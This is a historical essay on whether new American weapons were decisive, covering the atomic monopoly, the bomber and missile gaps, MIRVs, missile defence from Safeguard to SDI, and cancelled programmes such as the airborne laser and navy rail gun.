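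The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied Japan after Germany, concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bomb, the Soviet attack or an invasion. The survey's own interviews with Japanese officials gave this conclusion only mixed support. The conclusion also suited an air force that wanted credit for conventional bombing.

Many writers argue instead about President Truman's motives. That is a separate question from whether the bomb made Japan surrender, because a bomb dropped to impress Stalin could still have had that effect. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, thinks Truman mainly wanted to end the war and saw the bomb's effect on Stalin as a further benefit. The historian Gar Alperovitz thought the Soviet Union mattered more to the decision, a view that American Foreign Relations'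 *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* calls overstated but partly true.

The bomb probably shortened the war, since it was one of two shocks within four days that together broke a deadlock neither had yet broken alone. That is an enormous effect for one weapon. But other weapons had already ensured Japan's defeat, and it had lost its navy, most of its merchant ships and its access to imported oil. The bomb helped determine when and how that defeat came.

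### The size of the monopoly

The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945. The stockpile figures below come from the Department of Energy, and the last column shows what the armed forces were planning or thought they needed.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield, in tonnes of explosive | Military plans and estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 180,000 | 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities |
| 1947 | 13 | 260,000 | About 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union |
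| 1948 | 50 | 1,250,000 | At least 100 bombs available for war |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190,000 | An attack on 70 cities, which would not be enough |

Planners asked for far more bombs than existed because hardly anyone knew the size of the stockpile. The officers who requested 196 bombs assumed that a large number would be ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. Truman himself learned how few there were only in 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that a witness remembered him turning "grim and gray", and that the armed forces also lacked the teams to assemble the few bombs they had.

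Delivering the bombs would have been hard, as the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* explains. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. Assembling one bomb took 39 people nearly two days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for nuclear attack, he ordered a practice raid. In 303 runs, half the imaginary bombs fell more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far away for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy them. In a real attack, crews would also have had to find their targets. Many of their target folders were out of date, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, as Battle (2026) points out in *Atomic Cowboys*.

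Meanwhile the Soviet army could strike back without a bomb. American intelligence thought it could overrun continental Europe in about six months. In May 1949 a military committee reported that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway describes the war plan that followed as a repeat of the Second World War, in which the Allies would retreat, bomb, and eventually land in Europe again. He concludes that planners on both sides did not expect the bomb to win a world war by itself. So for the first few years, the people who would have had to use the bomb did not think it was decisive in the ordinary sense, even though it was the strongest candidate for a decisive weapon.

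### Preventive war and coercion

Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. They reasoned that if the Soviet Union was bound to get the bomb and a war was bound to follow, it would be better to fight while only one side had nuclear weapons. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, associates this logic with the philosopher Bertrand Russell and with Winston Churchill. The mathematician John von Neumann also held this view. The military historian Gentile found that the idea was widespread and influenced American planning, but that leaders were cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first.

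The same Pentagon study gives that moral aversion as probably the most important reason nobody acted. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that war was not inevitable because Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler. Truman's own feelings also mattered. The historian Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman had not fully understood what he was agreeing to in 1945 and afterwards became deeply hostile to nuclear weapons. He kept the bombs with a civilian agency despite the armed forces' repeated requests for them. Yet in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use them, and told his defense secretary that he would if he had to.

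These scruples may well have prevented an attack in 1949, but in 1946 and 1947 practical obstacles would have been enough to prevent one. To stop the Soviet bomb by force, the United States would have had to destroy laboratories and plants that it could not find, using a handful of weapons, and then face a Soviet advance towards the English Channel. A threat would have been hard to enforce for the same reason, because American officials could not have checked whether Stalin was complying.

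American leaders made few atomic threats. At a meeting in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly warned the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling continued, but Molotov went on stalling. Truman never threatened the Soviet Union explicitly. He came closest in July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, when he sent B-29s to Europe. The planes could not carry atomic bombs, and Soviet leaders probably knew this.

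### What Stalin did about it

Stalin said publicly that atomic bombs frightened only people with weak nerves, but in private he took them very seriously, and *The Soviet Union versus the United States* makes a good case that they made him careful. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped his demands on Turkey. When he cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, he left the air routes open. His officers kept working with Western officials to manage the flights that were defeating the blockade, and they did not jam the radars, which would have done the airlift great harm. He gave in and lifted the blockade in May 1949.

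The chapter acknowledges that it has little direct evidence that Soviet leaders were thinking of the bomb when they made these choices. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a terrible war and faced a far richer opponent, which could explain a good deal of its caution. The bomb did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe or starting the Berlin blockade. Holloway finds that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. He also thinks it gave the Americans the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the 1949 treaty that created NATO. That was probably the monopoly's most valuable result, though it fell far short of world domination.

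Stalin's other response was to build his own bomb. He ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The test came twenty months behind the Soviet government's schedule, but according to Houghton, the consensus in Washington had been that 1953 was the earliest probable date. American officials had earlier feared a German bomb when Germany was not building one, and they then failed to see that the Soviet Union had nearly finished its own.

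Spies at Los Alamos, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that this saved the Soviets a year or two, so without spies the American monopoly would probably have lasted until the early 1950s. The Soviets still had to make enough plutonium themselves, which was the slowest part of the work. The most useful fact, that such a bomb would explode, had been public since August 1945.

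In 1946, when the United States had its longest lead over the Soviet Union, it had only nine bombs. It had 170 in 1949, the year its monopoly ended, but nearly three-quarters of those were made that year. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that it had a decisive strategic advantage in these years and chose not to use it. The Americans remained far stronger for some time after the monopoly ended, because the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until 28 December 1949. But they now had to consider that a few Soviet bombs might get through, and that the Soviet Union would have more each year.

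## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came years earlier than most American officials had expected. Over the next decade they twice overestimated Soviet forces, believing the country had first hundreds of long-range bombers and then hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that it did not have. The people who called for more American missiles wanted them because they believed the Soviet Union was about to get more, and few of them thought the missiles would win a war.

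### The bomber gap

In July 1955 foreign visitors to a Moscow air show counted more heavy jet bombers than they thought the Soviet air force owned. The pilots had apparently circled back and flown past again. American analysts were already worried about these bombers, and between 1954 and 1957 they forecast a fleet of several hundred. The Soviet Union eventually built only 93 of them, alongside a slower propeller-driven type, and the jets could not attack the United States and return without refuelling. In February 1960 *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a secret American intelligence estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the whole Soviet heavy bomber force at 135 for the middle of that year.

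The United States meanwhile expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft. Fear of a bomber gap does not explain all of this growth, because most of the aircraft were medium bombers that American factories had been building since before 1954. But it gave the air force a good argument for more money, and in 1956 Congress gave the service about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union that summer, and its flights gradually showed that the Soviets did not have the bombers Americans had feared.

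### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM on 21 August 1957. It put the satellite Sputnik into orbit on 4 October, and a much heavier one, weighing 1,120 pounds, on 3 November. American analysts thought all three launches had probably used the same main rocket stages. An American ICBM did not fly its full range until November 1958.

Four days after the Soviets launched their second satellite, a panel of outside experts delivered the Gaither Report, named after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The panel grew out of a debate about fallout shelters, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and more than ninety people took part. They reported that the real protection for American cities was Strategic Air Command's threat of retaliation, and that this threat might soon fail. Strategic Air Command kept its bombers at a limited number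 of bases, and the United States had no radar that could warn of a missile attack. If the Soviets had enough missiles, they could destroy most of the bombers on the ground, and the United States would lose its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack.

The panel wanted perhaps 500 bombers ready to take off at short notice and shelters for many of the rest. It also wanted to raise the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and the planned number of submarines carrying Polaris missiles from six to 18. These and other measures to strengthen deterrence would have cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters and other protection for civilians would have cost another $25 billion. Together, the two sets of measures would have increased a defence budget of $38 billion a year by nearly a quarter.

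The panel expected the danger to become critical in 1959 or early 1960, but complained of having "too few solid facts" about what the Soviet Union could do. It treated the end of the bomber gap as a sign of a missile gap, reasoning that the Soviets had recently built so few long-range bombers because they were probably shifting their effort to missiles.

Eisenhower was not convinced. His science adviser, James Killian, asked whether the panel's conclusion about the bombers was valid, according to minutes in an archive run by ICAAD, a human-rights group. The report had no immediate effect on nuclear programmes beyond a slight rise in defence spending, according to the foreword to a congressional reprint, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976). But newspapers soon published its contents, and the warning of a missile gap lasted longer than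 the recommendations.

### Where the figure of 500 missiles came from

The official forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services prepared together. In December 1957, the estimate *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957) predicted that the Soviets would have their first ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

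In *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (CIA, 1959), an official explained that the analysts had no evidence of Soviet intentions and had picked the figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, as yardsticks for how fast the Soviet Union could build them. But the analysts also believed that it would build them as fast as possible. Their evidence was two test flights and two satellites, and the intelligence chief of the Joint Staff doubted that the first two flights were missile tests.

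The same memorandum shows how the forecast persisted despite evidence against it. By May 1958 the Soviets had tested fewer missiles than expected, so the analysts moved the schedule back by about six months. By November they had seen no further successful full-range tests. They now thought the Soviets would probably not have 500 missiles until 1962, because launch sites were harder to build than the analysts had assumed. But they still expected the first missiles in 1959, partly because they suspected that the Soviets had a different approach to testing, though the simplest explanation for the lack of tests was that the programme was going slowly.

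The table shows how estimates of the number of Soviet missiles ready on launchers in 1961 fell as better evidence arrived. The February 1960 figures come from the estimate that also counted the bombers, and the later 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961). The last two rows come from *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

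| Date of estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| Later in 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

By the time of the June 1961 estimate, analysts had examined about 100 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs and ruled out most of them. They could not positively identify any launch site apart from the test range. They thought the evidence supported a minimum of two to four working sites with four or six launchers each, or 8 to 24 launchers in total. They then added an allowance for launchers they had probably missed, which raised the estimate to 50 to 100. Three months later, with much better coverage, they settled on 10 to 25, almost the same range the evidence had supported in June.

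Most of the new coverage came from the first American spy satellites. The 1961 estimate said only that the Soviets might be limited to a token salvo from a few launchers. Popular accounts often say that it found four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, but the number four is not in the estimate and comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND. Ellsberg seems to have been right about the missiles, however. In October 1963, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (Office of the Historian, 1963) concluded that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first ICBM, all at one complex. The missile gap in 1961 was therefore about ten to one in America's favour.

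### Why the error lasted

Soviet secrecy made the error possible. The Soviets moved missile equipment at night, kept the names of their test ranges out of print long after Western newspapers had published them, and gave missile crews false postal addresses. The United States stopped flying U-2s over the country after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, before satellites could replace them.

Soviet secrecy did not by itself imply a large force, and the American services drew opposite conclusions from it. The Army and Navy pointed out that the Soviet missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and depended on railways, so a big programme would have been hard to hide. The Air Force took the secrecy as a sign of how much the Soviets valued their missiles, the same kind of conclusion Dornberger had drawn from Robert Goddard's silence. It listed more than twenty further areas that might contain launch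 sites and said that if some proved empty, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them," so no search could have refuted its position.

Khrushchev encouraged the belief. His government announced in January 1959 that it was mass-producing ICBMs, and he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had some reason to take such announcements seriously, since earlier Soviet claims about missiles had usually been true. By June 1961 they had a report, which they put in a footnote, that senior Soviet officers dismissed the talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs as a pretence meant to impress the West.

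The services also had money at stake. The Air Force would operate the American ICBMs, and its estimates of the Soviet force were usually the highest. In June 1961 it predicted 1,450 Soviet launchers by 1966. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. But self-interest explains the differences between the services better than it explains the whole error. The State Department did not buy missiles, yet in June 1961 it still thought the Soviets had 75 to 125 launchers and possibly 200. In February 1960 even the Army and Navy had expected about 140. They may have been right in 1961 partly because a low number suited them, so their accuracy is weak evidence that their method was sound.

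Some of the alarm began before Sputnik. In an essay in *Foreign Policy Futures* (Manuzzi, Canales and colleagues, 2026), Carl Parkin traces it to Trevor Gardner, the air force official who did most to launch the American ICBM programme. Gardner resigned because he thought the programme was moving too slowly, then told Congress and the press that the country was losing a race on which the fate of the world depended. He kept making this claim even after his former colleague Bernard Schriever, the general running the programme, testified that it was going well.

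John F. Kennedy and other Democrats then made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Eisenhower could not easily answer them without revealing what the spy planes had seen. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy believed what he was saying. Officials briefed him during the campaign, which some take as proof that he knew his claims were false. But the secret estimates of that year still projected that the Soviets would have between 50 and 200 missiles by mid-1961, so an honest briefing could well have left him worried.

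Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* is the best-known account of what it was like to hold this belief. When he arrived in the summer of 1958 at RAND, which did much of its research for the Air Force, his colleagues were obsessed with preventing a Soviet surprise attack. They worked at all hours and talked about little else at lunch. He and another young economist did not join the generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. He and his colleagues felt they understood the danger better than Congress or the public did because they had access to secret estimates, but he later concluded that this access had misled them.

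This is one participant's view, written long after he had become a prominent opponent of nuclear weapons, and some of it is doubtful. He remembers forecasts of several hundred Soviet ICBMs as early as 1959, but by the time he arrived the official forecast was about ten in 1959 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. He may be recalling Air Force figures, or the projected outcome of a crash programme. His point about secrecy is more convincing. Outsiders could not check the estimates, and people who could read them had little reason to think that newspapers or dissenting colleagues knew better.

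### What the missile gap changed

Kennedy won more money for several of the weapons the Gaither panel had wanted, though Congress would not pay for his shelters. The build-up continued after the September 1961 estimate removed its original justification. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 Polaris submarines, far more than the 600 ICBMs and roughly eighteen submarines the alarmed panel had proposed. The commander of the American bombers had reportedly wanted 10,000 Minutemen. John Gresham also gives this figure, in a somewhat garbled form.

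The clearest waste was probably the Atlas, the first American ICBM. It entered service in 1959 and the air force retired it in 1965. Parkin puts the cost of developing and deploying it at $43 billion, apparently in today's money. The United States was hurrying to match the Soviets, whose first ICBM was just as awkward. But in about 1958 the Soviets seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile. Germany could have made much the same choice with the V-2.

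It is harder to say how much fear of a missile gap sped up the American buildup. The Air Force had made the ICBM its highest priority well before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union did test an ICBM in August 1957, so the United States would almost certainly have had ICBMs by the early 1960s anyway. The fear probably had more effect on how many it built and how quickly it deployed them. Without it, the United States might have built a large force a few years later, perhaps with fewer Atlases.

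Defenders of the programme can also say that the missiles were useful whether or not the gap existed. The bombers were vulnerable in 1957, even to a surprise attack by other bombers. Submarines at sea and missiles in hardened silos solved that problem. In June 1961 analysts calculated that about 100 Soviet launchers might severely damage the main bomber bases, but that the Soviets would need several thousand to attack all the hardened silos the United States was planning. A leader who knows his forces can survive an attack has less reason to fire them on a doubtful warning, which makes everyone safer.

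This is a good argument for hardened silos, submarines and bombers on alert. It does not justify the size of the force, since a country can deter an attack without matching an inflated estimate of enemy missiles. A real Soviet lead would not have been decisive for long either. In February 1960 most intelligence agencies thought that even 400 to 500 Soviet missiles in mid-1961 would have left the Soviet Union exposed to retaliation from airborne bombers, submarines and aircraft carriers. The Air Force disagreed. It believed that the Soviets were aiming for "decisive military superiority" and might get it.

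The government corrected the error clumsily. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters in a private briefing that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The public correction came on 21 October, when his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, declared that the United States could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. Ellsberg had contributed to the speech, which came during a Soviet party congress and four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin. The timing made it look like a deliberate humiliation.

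On 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, Khrushchev announced the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded. The test itself, on 30 October, is therefore unlikely to have been a reply to the speech, though some people see it as one. The speech is more plausibly linked to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about ICBMs, but according to the September 1961 estimate he had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from the Soviet Union. He had other motives too, including defending Cuba, so the speech was at most one cause of the crisis.

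Those medium-range missiles also weaken one of Ellsberg's conclusions. He thought the tiny ICBM force had virtually demolished the idea that the Soviet Union was bent on conquest. The small ICBM force did show that Khrushchev had passed up his best chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States. But he had meanwhile built a large force aimed at Europe, and the September estimate attributed his restraint on ICBMs chiefly to the cumbersome design of the first model.

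After the missile gap, American intelligence began to underestimate the Soviet Union again, as it had before the atomic test of 1949. In October 1963 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but they had more than 1,000 by the end of 1969. An internal history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development* (CIA), attributes the underestimate to analysts' failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American deployments. If that was the Soviets' aim, the United States had helped to create a missile race by building up its forces in response to a gap that did not exist.

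## American weapons programmes from multiple warheads to the rail gun, 1967 to 2026

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in missile numbers, so American officials looked for an advantage in quality. Over the next half-century the United States paid for a series of weapons that supporters called revolutionary. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin surveys several of them, and one of his most instructive cases is a weapon that worked. He concludes that the United States is often too hopeful about what a new weapon will do in the short run.

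### Multiple warheads and the last move

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which let a single missile attack several targets. After the main rocket burns out, a platform carrying the warheads steers with its own small engines, releases one warhead, changes course and releases the next.

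The United States built MIRVs partly because of another false gap. In 1966, American campaigners warned that the Soviet Union was about to deploy an advanced defence against missiles. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, two Russian specialists writing in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016), call this threat completely overblown, since the Soviets deployed only a limited system around Moscow. McNamara, still defence secretary, expected MIRVs to overwhelm any such defence. They also helped him resist demands for more missiles, because each existing missile could now strike several targets.

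The first MIRVs entered service in 1970. By 1978 they had added about 5,000 warheads to the American arsenal, roughly doubling it, without any increase in the planned number of missiles.

According to Lin, American policymakers assumed that for a generation nobody would match American skill at making small warheads. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called MIRVs the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. Two years earlier, the physicist Herbert York had coined the phrase "fallacy of the last move" for this kind of thinking.

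The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in about 1974. Its engineers still lagged in making small warheads, but their missiles were so large that this mattered less. The largest Soviet missile carried eight warheads, and later ten, compared with three on the American Minuteman III.

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, blames President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for misjudging the speed of the Soviet programme. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the new five-year arms agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was probably right about the numbers. The Soviet Union had about 3,700 warheads in 1972 and later added around 500 a year to its land-based missiles, so it would have had a little over 5,000 in 1977, when the United States was approaching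 10,000. But the lead mattered much less once Soviet warheads could threaten American missiles on the ground.

MIRVs changed the arithmetic of a first strike:

silos destroyed per missile fired = warheads per missile ÷ warheads needed per silo

If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo, attacking with single-warhead missiles leaves it worse off, because it uses two missiles for every one it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can destroy five, and two hundred such missiles could attack all 1,000 American Minutemen. Multiple warheads therefore gave both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis. From around the mid-1970s the Soviet Union also prepared to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which made war by false alarm more likely. Arbatov and Dvorkin say it might have done this anyway, but that American improvements made it a higher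 priority.

MIRVs made a first strike more tempting, but it would still have been suicidal, because even a perfect attack on the Minuteman missiles would have left American submarines at sea with thousands of warheads. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such an attack would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", according to *SALT II*, a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office.

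### Warnings and the ban that Nixon avoided

Several officials predicted the Soviet reply. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms-control agency, said in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". In a State Department memorandum, *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) predicted that the United States would move ahead quickly in the early 1970s and that the Soviets would then exploit a missile with seven times Minuteman's payload. Spiers estimated that they could have 3,300 warheads capable of destroying silos by the end of the decade. By the late 1970s their new missiles carried more than 3,000 increasingly accurate warheads. This forecast was much better than those behind the missile gap, and the government had it two years before signing an agreement that left MIRVs unlimited.

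Nixon would not let Smith propose a simple ban on multiple warheads. To placate Congress, Nixon offered a ban in 1970 that required inspections at missile sites, which he and Kissinger expected the Soviets to refuse. The State Department thought each side could monitor a ban on flight tests without such inspections, but the Pentagon disagreed. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, argues that verification was a secondary concern and that the administration mainly wanted freedom of action. William Hyland, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, later wrote that the decision had changed strategic relations "to the detriment of American security" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

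There are serious arguments in defence of the American decision to deploy MIRVs. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, argue that American leaders feared an apparent Soviet lead would embolden Moscow and worry allies. If so, MIRVs could be useful even without giving a permanent advantage. The Soviets might also have rejected a ban because, as Spiers pointed out, the Americans had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs, while a ban on tests would have stopped the Soviets from catching up. It is therefore doubtful that the United States could have got a ban, but that is a poor reason for making an offer designed to fail.

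In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. In 2010 the Pentagon announced that it would return all its Minuteman missiles to single warheads anyway, to reduce the incentive to strike first, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* reports.

### Safeguard

In 1961 the army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system that used nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down missiles. In 1966 the secretary of the army testified that engineers had solved all the major problems with its successor. Lin quotes both assurances, which addressed whether the equipment would work but did not settle whether it would still be useful after the Soviet Union had responded.

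In 1969 Nixon turned the project into Safeguard, which was mainly meant to protect Minuteman silos. It survived in the Senate by a single vote. The full plan called for twelve sites with 879 interceptor launchers. Spiers feared 3,300 silo-destroying warheads, and more than 2,000 of them would have got through even if every launcher had fired one interceptor and every interceptor had destroyed a warhead. The arms agreements of 1972 limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each.

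The army opened its only Safeguard missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975. The United States closed it within months because it was too expensive and probably could not stop a large attack. Historians usually put the cost at around $6 billion. American missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) had encouraged the Soviets to build their own, which made Safeguard nearly useless.

A weak defence can still tie up an enemy's weapons. In the late 1960s the American air force aimed more than 100 Minutemen, over a tenth of the country's intercontinental missiles, at Soviet missile-defence sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). The Moscow system had only 64 launchers. Tying up so many missiles was a smaller gain for the Soviets than it appears, because the Americans already owned them. The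 defence also gave the Americans a reason to build more warheads, so the Soviet Union may well have ended up less safe.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was supposed to protect the whole country with satellites, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and non-nuclear interceptors. Its director, James Abrahamson, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it".

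The administration's own adviser Paul Nitze set a harder test. Adding to the defence had to cost less than the extra missiles or decoys the Soviets would need to defeat it. SDI never showed that it could pass this test, a version of the cost-exchange ratio. In 1993 the Pentagon renamed the programme and shifted its emphasis to shorter-range missiles. Lin says that the government had spent tens of billions of dollars and that no defensive weapon ever entered service as a result. Abrahamson and another former director later put the investment at $30 billion, in a paper on what the country had got for it. Lin's verdict is slightly harsh, since later interceptors drew on some of the research, but none provides the shield Reagan wanted.

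Supporters reply that SDI achieved something more valuable by pressing the Soviet Union to give up the Cold War. They argue that it convinced Soviet leaders they could not afford another technological contest, and so pushed them towards reform and arms control. Margaret Thatcher, British prime minister at the time, called SDI the most important decision of Reagan's presidency.

Soviet leaders took the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. If Gorbachev had thought SDI was harmless, he would have had little reason to let it block a deal he wanted.

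Later events fit the argument less well. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, and he signed that treaty in December while the American research continued. This looks more like a decision that SDI was not worth worrying about so much than a surrender under pressure. The Soviets also had cheaper ways to respond than building a shield of their own. Arbatov and Dvorkin describe the decoys and jamming devices that Soviet missile designers already had for confusing a defence. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who has studied official Soviet documents from the period, concluded that SDI complicated arms control but did not decide its outcome. The Soviet economy had been slowing since well before SDI was announced in 1983.

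SDI probably added to Soviet anxiety and gave the Americans something to bargain with, although Reagan declined to trade it. The evidence that it bankrupted the Soviet Union or ended the Cold War is weak. Any benefit also depended on Soviet leaders overestimating the technology as the Americans did. A government cannot easily plan on that, and a frightened rival may build more weapons instead of making concessions.

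### The laser, the army network and the rail gun

Three later programmes had less ambitious goals than SDI, but the Pentagon cancelled them too. The laser's cost is a rough figure from news reports when the programme ended, and the costs of the other two come from Lin.

| Programme | Promise | Spending | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne laser | Shoot down missiles just after launch, from a converted Boeing 747 | About $5 billion | The aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace | Mothballed in 2011 |
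| Future Combat Systems | Link lighter army vehicles, drones, robots and sensors in one network | At least $19 billion | Information could not replace armour | Cancelled in 2009 |
| Navy rail gun | Fire shells more than 200 nautical miles using electricity instead of explosive propellant | About $500 million over fifteen years | Barrel wear, slow firing and too little electrical power on ships | Cancelled in 2021 |

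The airborne laser shows that a successful test doesn't prove a weapon is practical. In 1997 Sheila Widnall, the air force secretary, said it might belong in the same league as the atomic bomb and the microchip. It destroyed a ballistic missile in a test in February 2010. But Robert Gates, the defense secretary, objected that using it would require a fleet of 747s flying slowly over hostile territory, waiting for a missile launch. Better aim would not have solved that problem, which the Pentagon could have identified on paper before building anything.

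The army thought that soldiers who knew where the enemy was would not need such heavy vehicles. This assumed that sensors could find the enemy. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents hid bombs beside roads, and crews often had no warning before one exploded. Gates cancelled the vehicles partly because the army had not learned enough from those wars. Parts of the network continued in other programmes, so not all of the $19 billion was lost.

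The rail gun was the most defensible of the three. It fired projectiles at more than five times the speed of sound, and the navy abandoned it before putting it into service. Fifteen years of work cost about a fortieth as much as Future Combat Systems. The average of $33 million a year was less than a ten-thousandth of the $384 billion that the Pentagon's 2026 budget gives to buying and developing equipment. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether a new kind of gun was practical, even though its supporters had promised far more than an experiment.

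### The programmes that worked

The US government also developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and GPS. The first two were part of an effort in the 1970s and 1980s to offset the Soviet army's size without threatening nuclear war.

Bombing became far more accurate. In wartime Germany, a fifth of American bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. If those had spread evenly over a circle of that radius, only about one in 4,600 of all the bombs dropped would have landed within ten metres of the aiming point. Modern guided weapons can often land within metres of a target from hundreds of kilometres away, so one aircraft can attempt what once took a huge raid, provided that somebody knows where the target is.

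Stealth aircraft have shapes and materials that send little radar energy back to the receiver. They partly reversed the advantage that radar had given defenders since the 1930s. The new weapons were never used against the Soviet army they were meant to stop, but in 1991 they helped defeat Iraqi forces modelled on it.

GPS had a less promising start. In the 1970s many people doubted that it was technically feasible, and at the start of the 1991 Gulf War portable receivers weighed eight kilograms and were difficult to use. Now nearly every mobile American weapon or vehicle relies on GPS, as do many civilian businesses.

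Rivals could respond to these programmes too. China has adopted many of the same methods and uses long-range weapons to keep American forces, especially aircraft carriers, away from its coast. American reliance on GPS also gives an enemy a reason to jam it. Still, the advantage lasted much longer than the one from MIRVs, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed soon after the new weapons arrived.

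Counting the successes as well as the failures makes it harder to say whether the United States has been too optimistic overall. Lin mostly chose technologies that people had described in extravagant terms, so we cannot use his list to estimate what fraction of all programmes fail. Even a high failure rate would not prove that the spending was unwise. If one programme in ten produces something as useful as GPS, a government can afford several failures on the scale of the rail gun, but far fewer on the scale of SDI. Lin's conclusion is strongest where officials committed large sums before they had evidence, or ignored an obstacle they could have seen.

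### Why officials expected too much

Lin offers psychological, cultural and organisational explanations for excessive optimism. They overlap, and some fit these programmes much better than others.

The planning fallacy is the habit of basing a forecast on the best case and ignoring how similar projects turned out. Missile defence is a good example, because each new plan followed earlier ones that had failed. In 2025 President Trump announced another national shield, Golden Dome, which was to cost $175 billion and be finished in about three years. Lin illustrates the fallacy with a missile-defence plan of the same price and schedule. The fallacy explains the airborne laser less well, because that programme had few close precedents and its worst flaw was the plan for using it.

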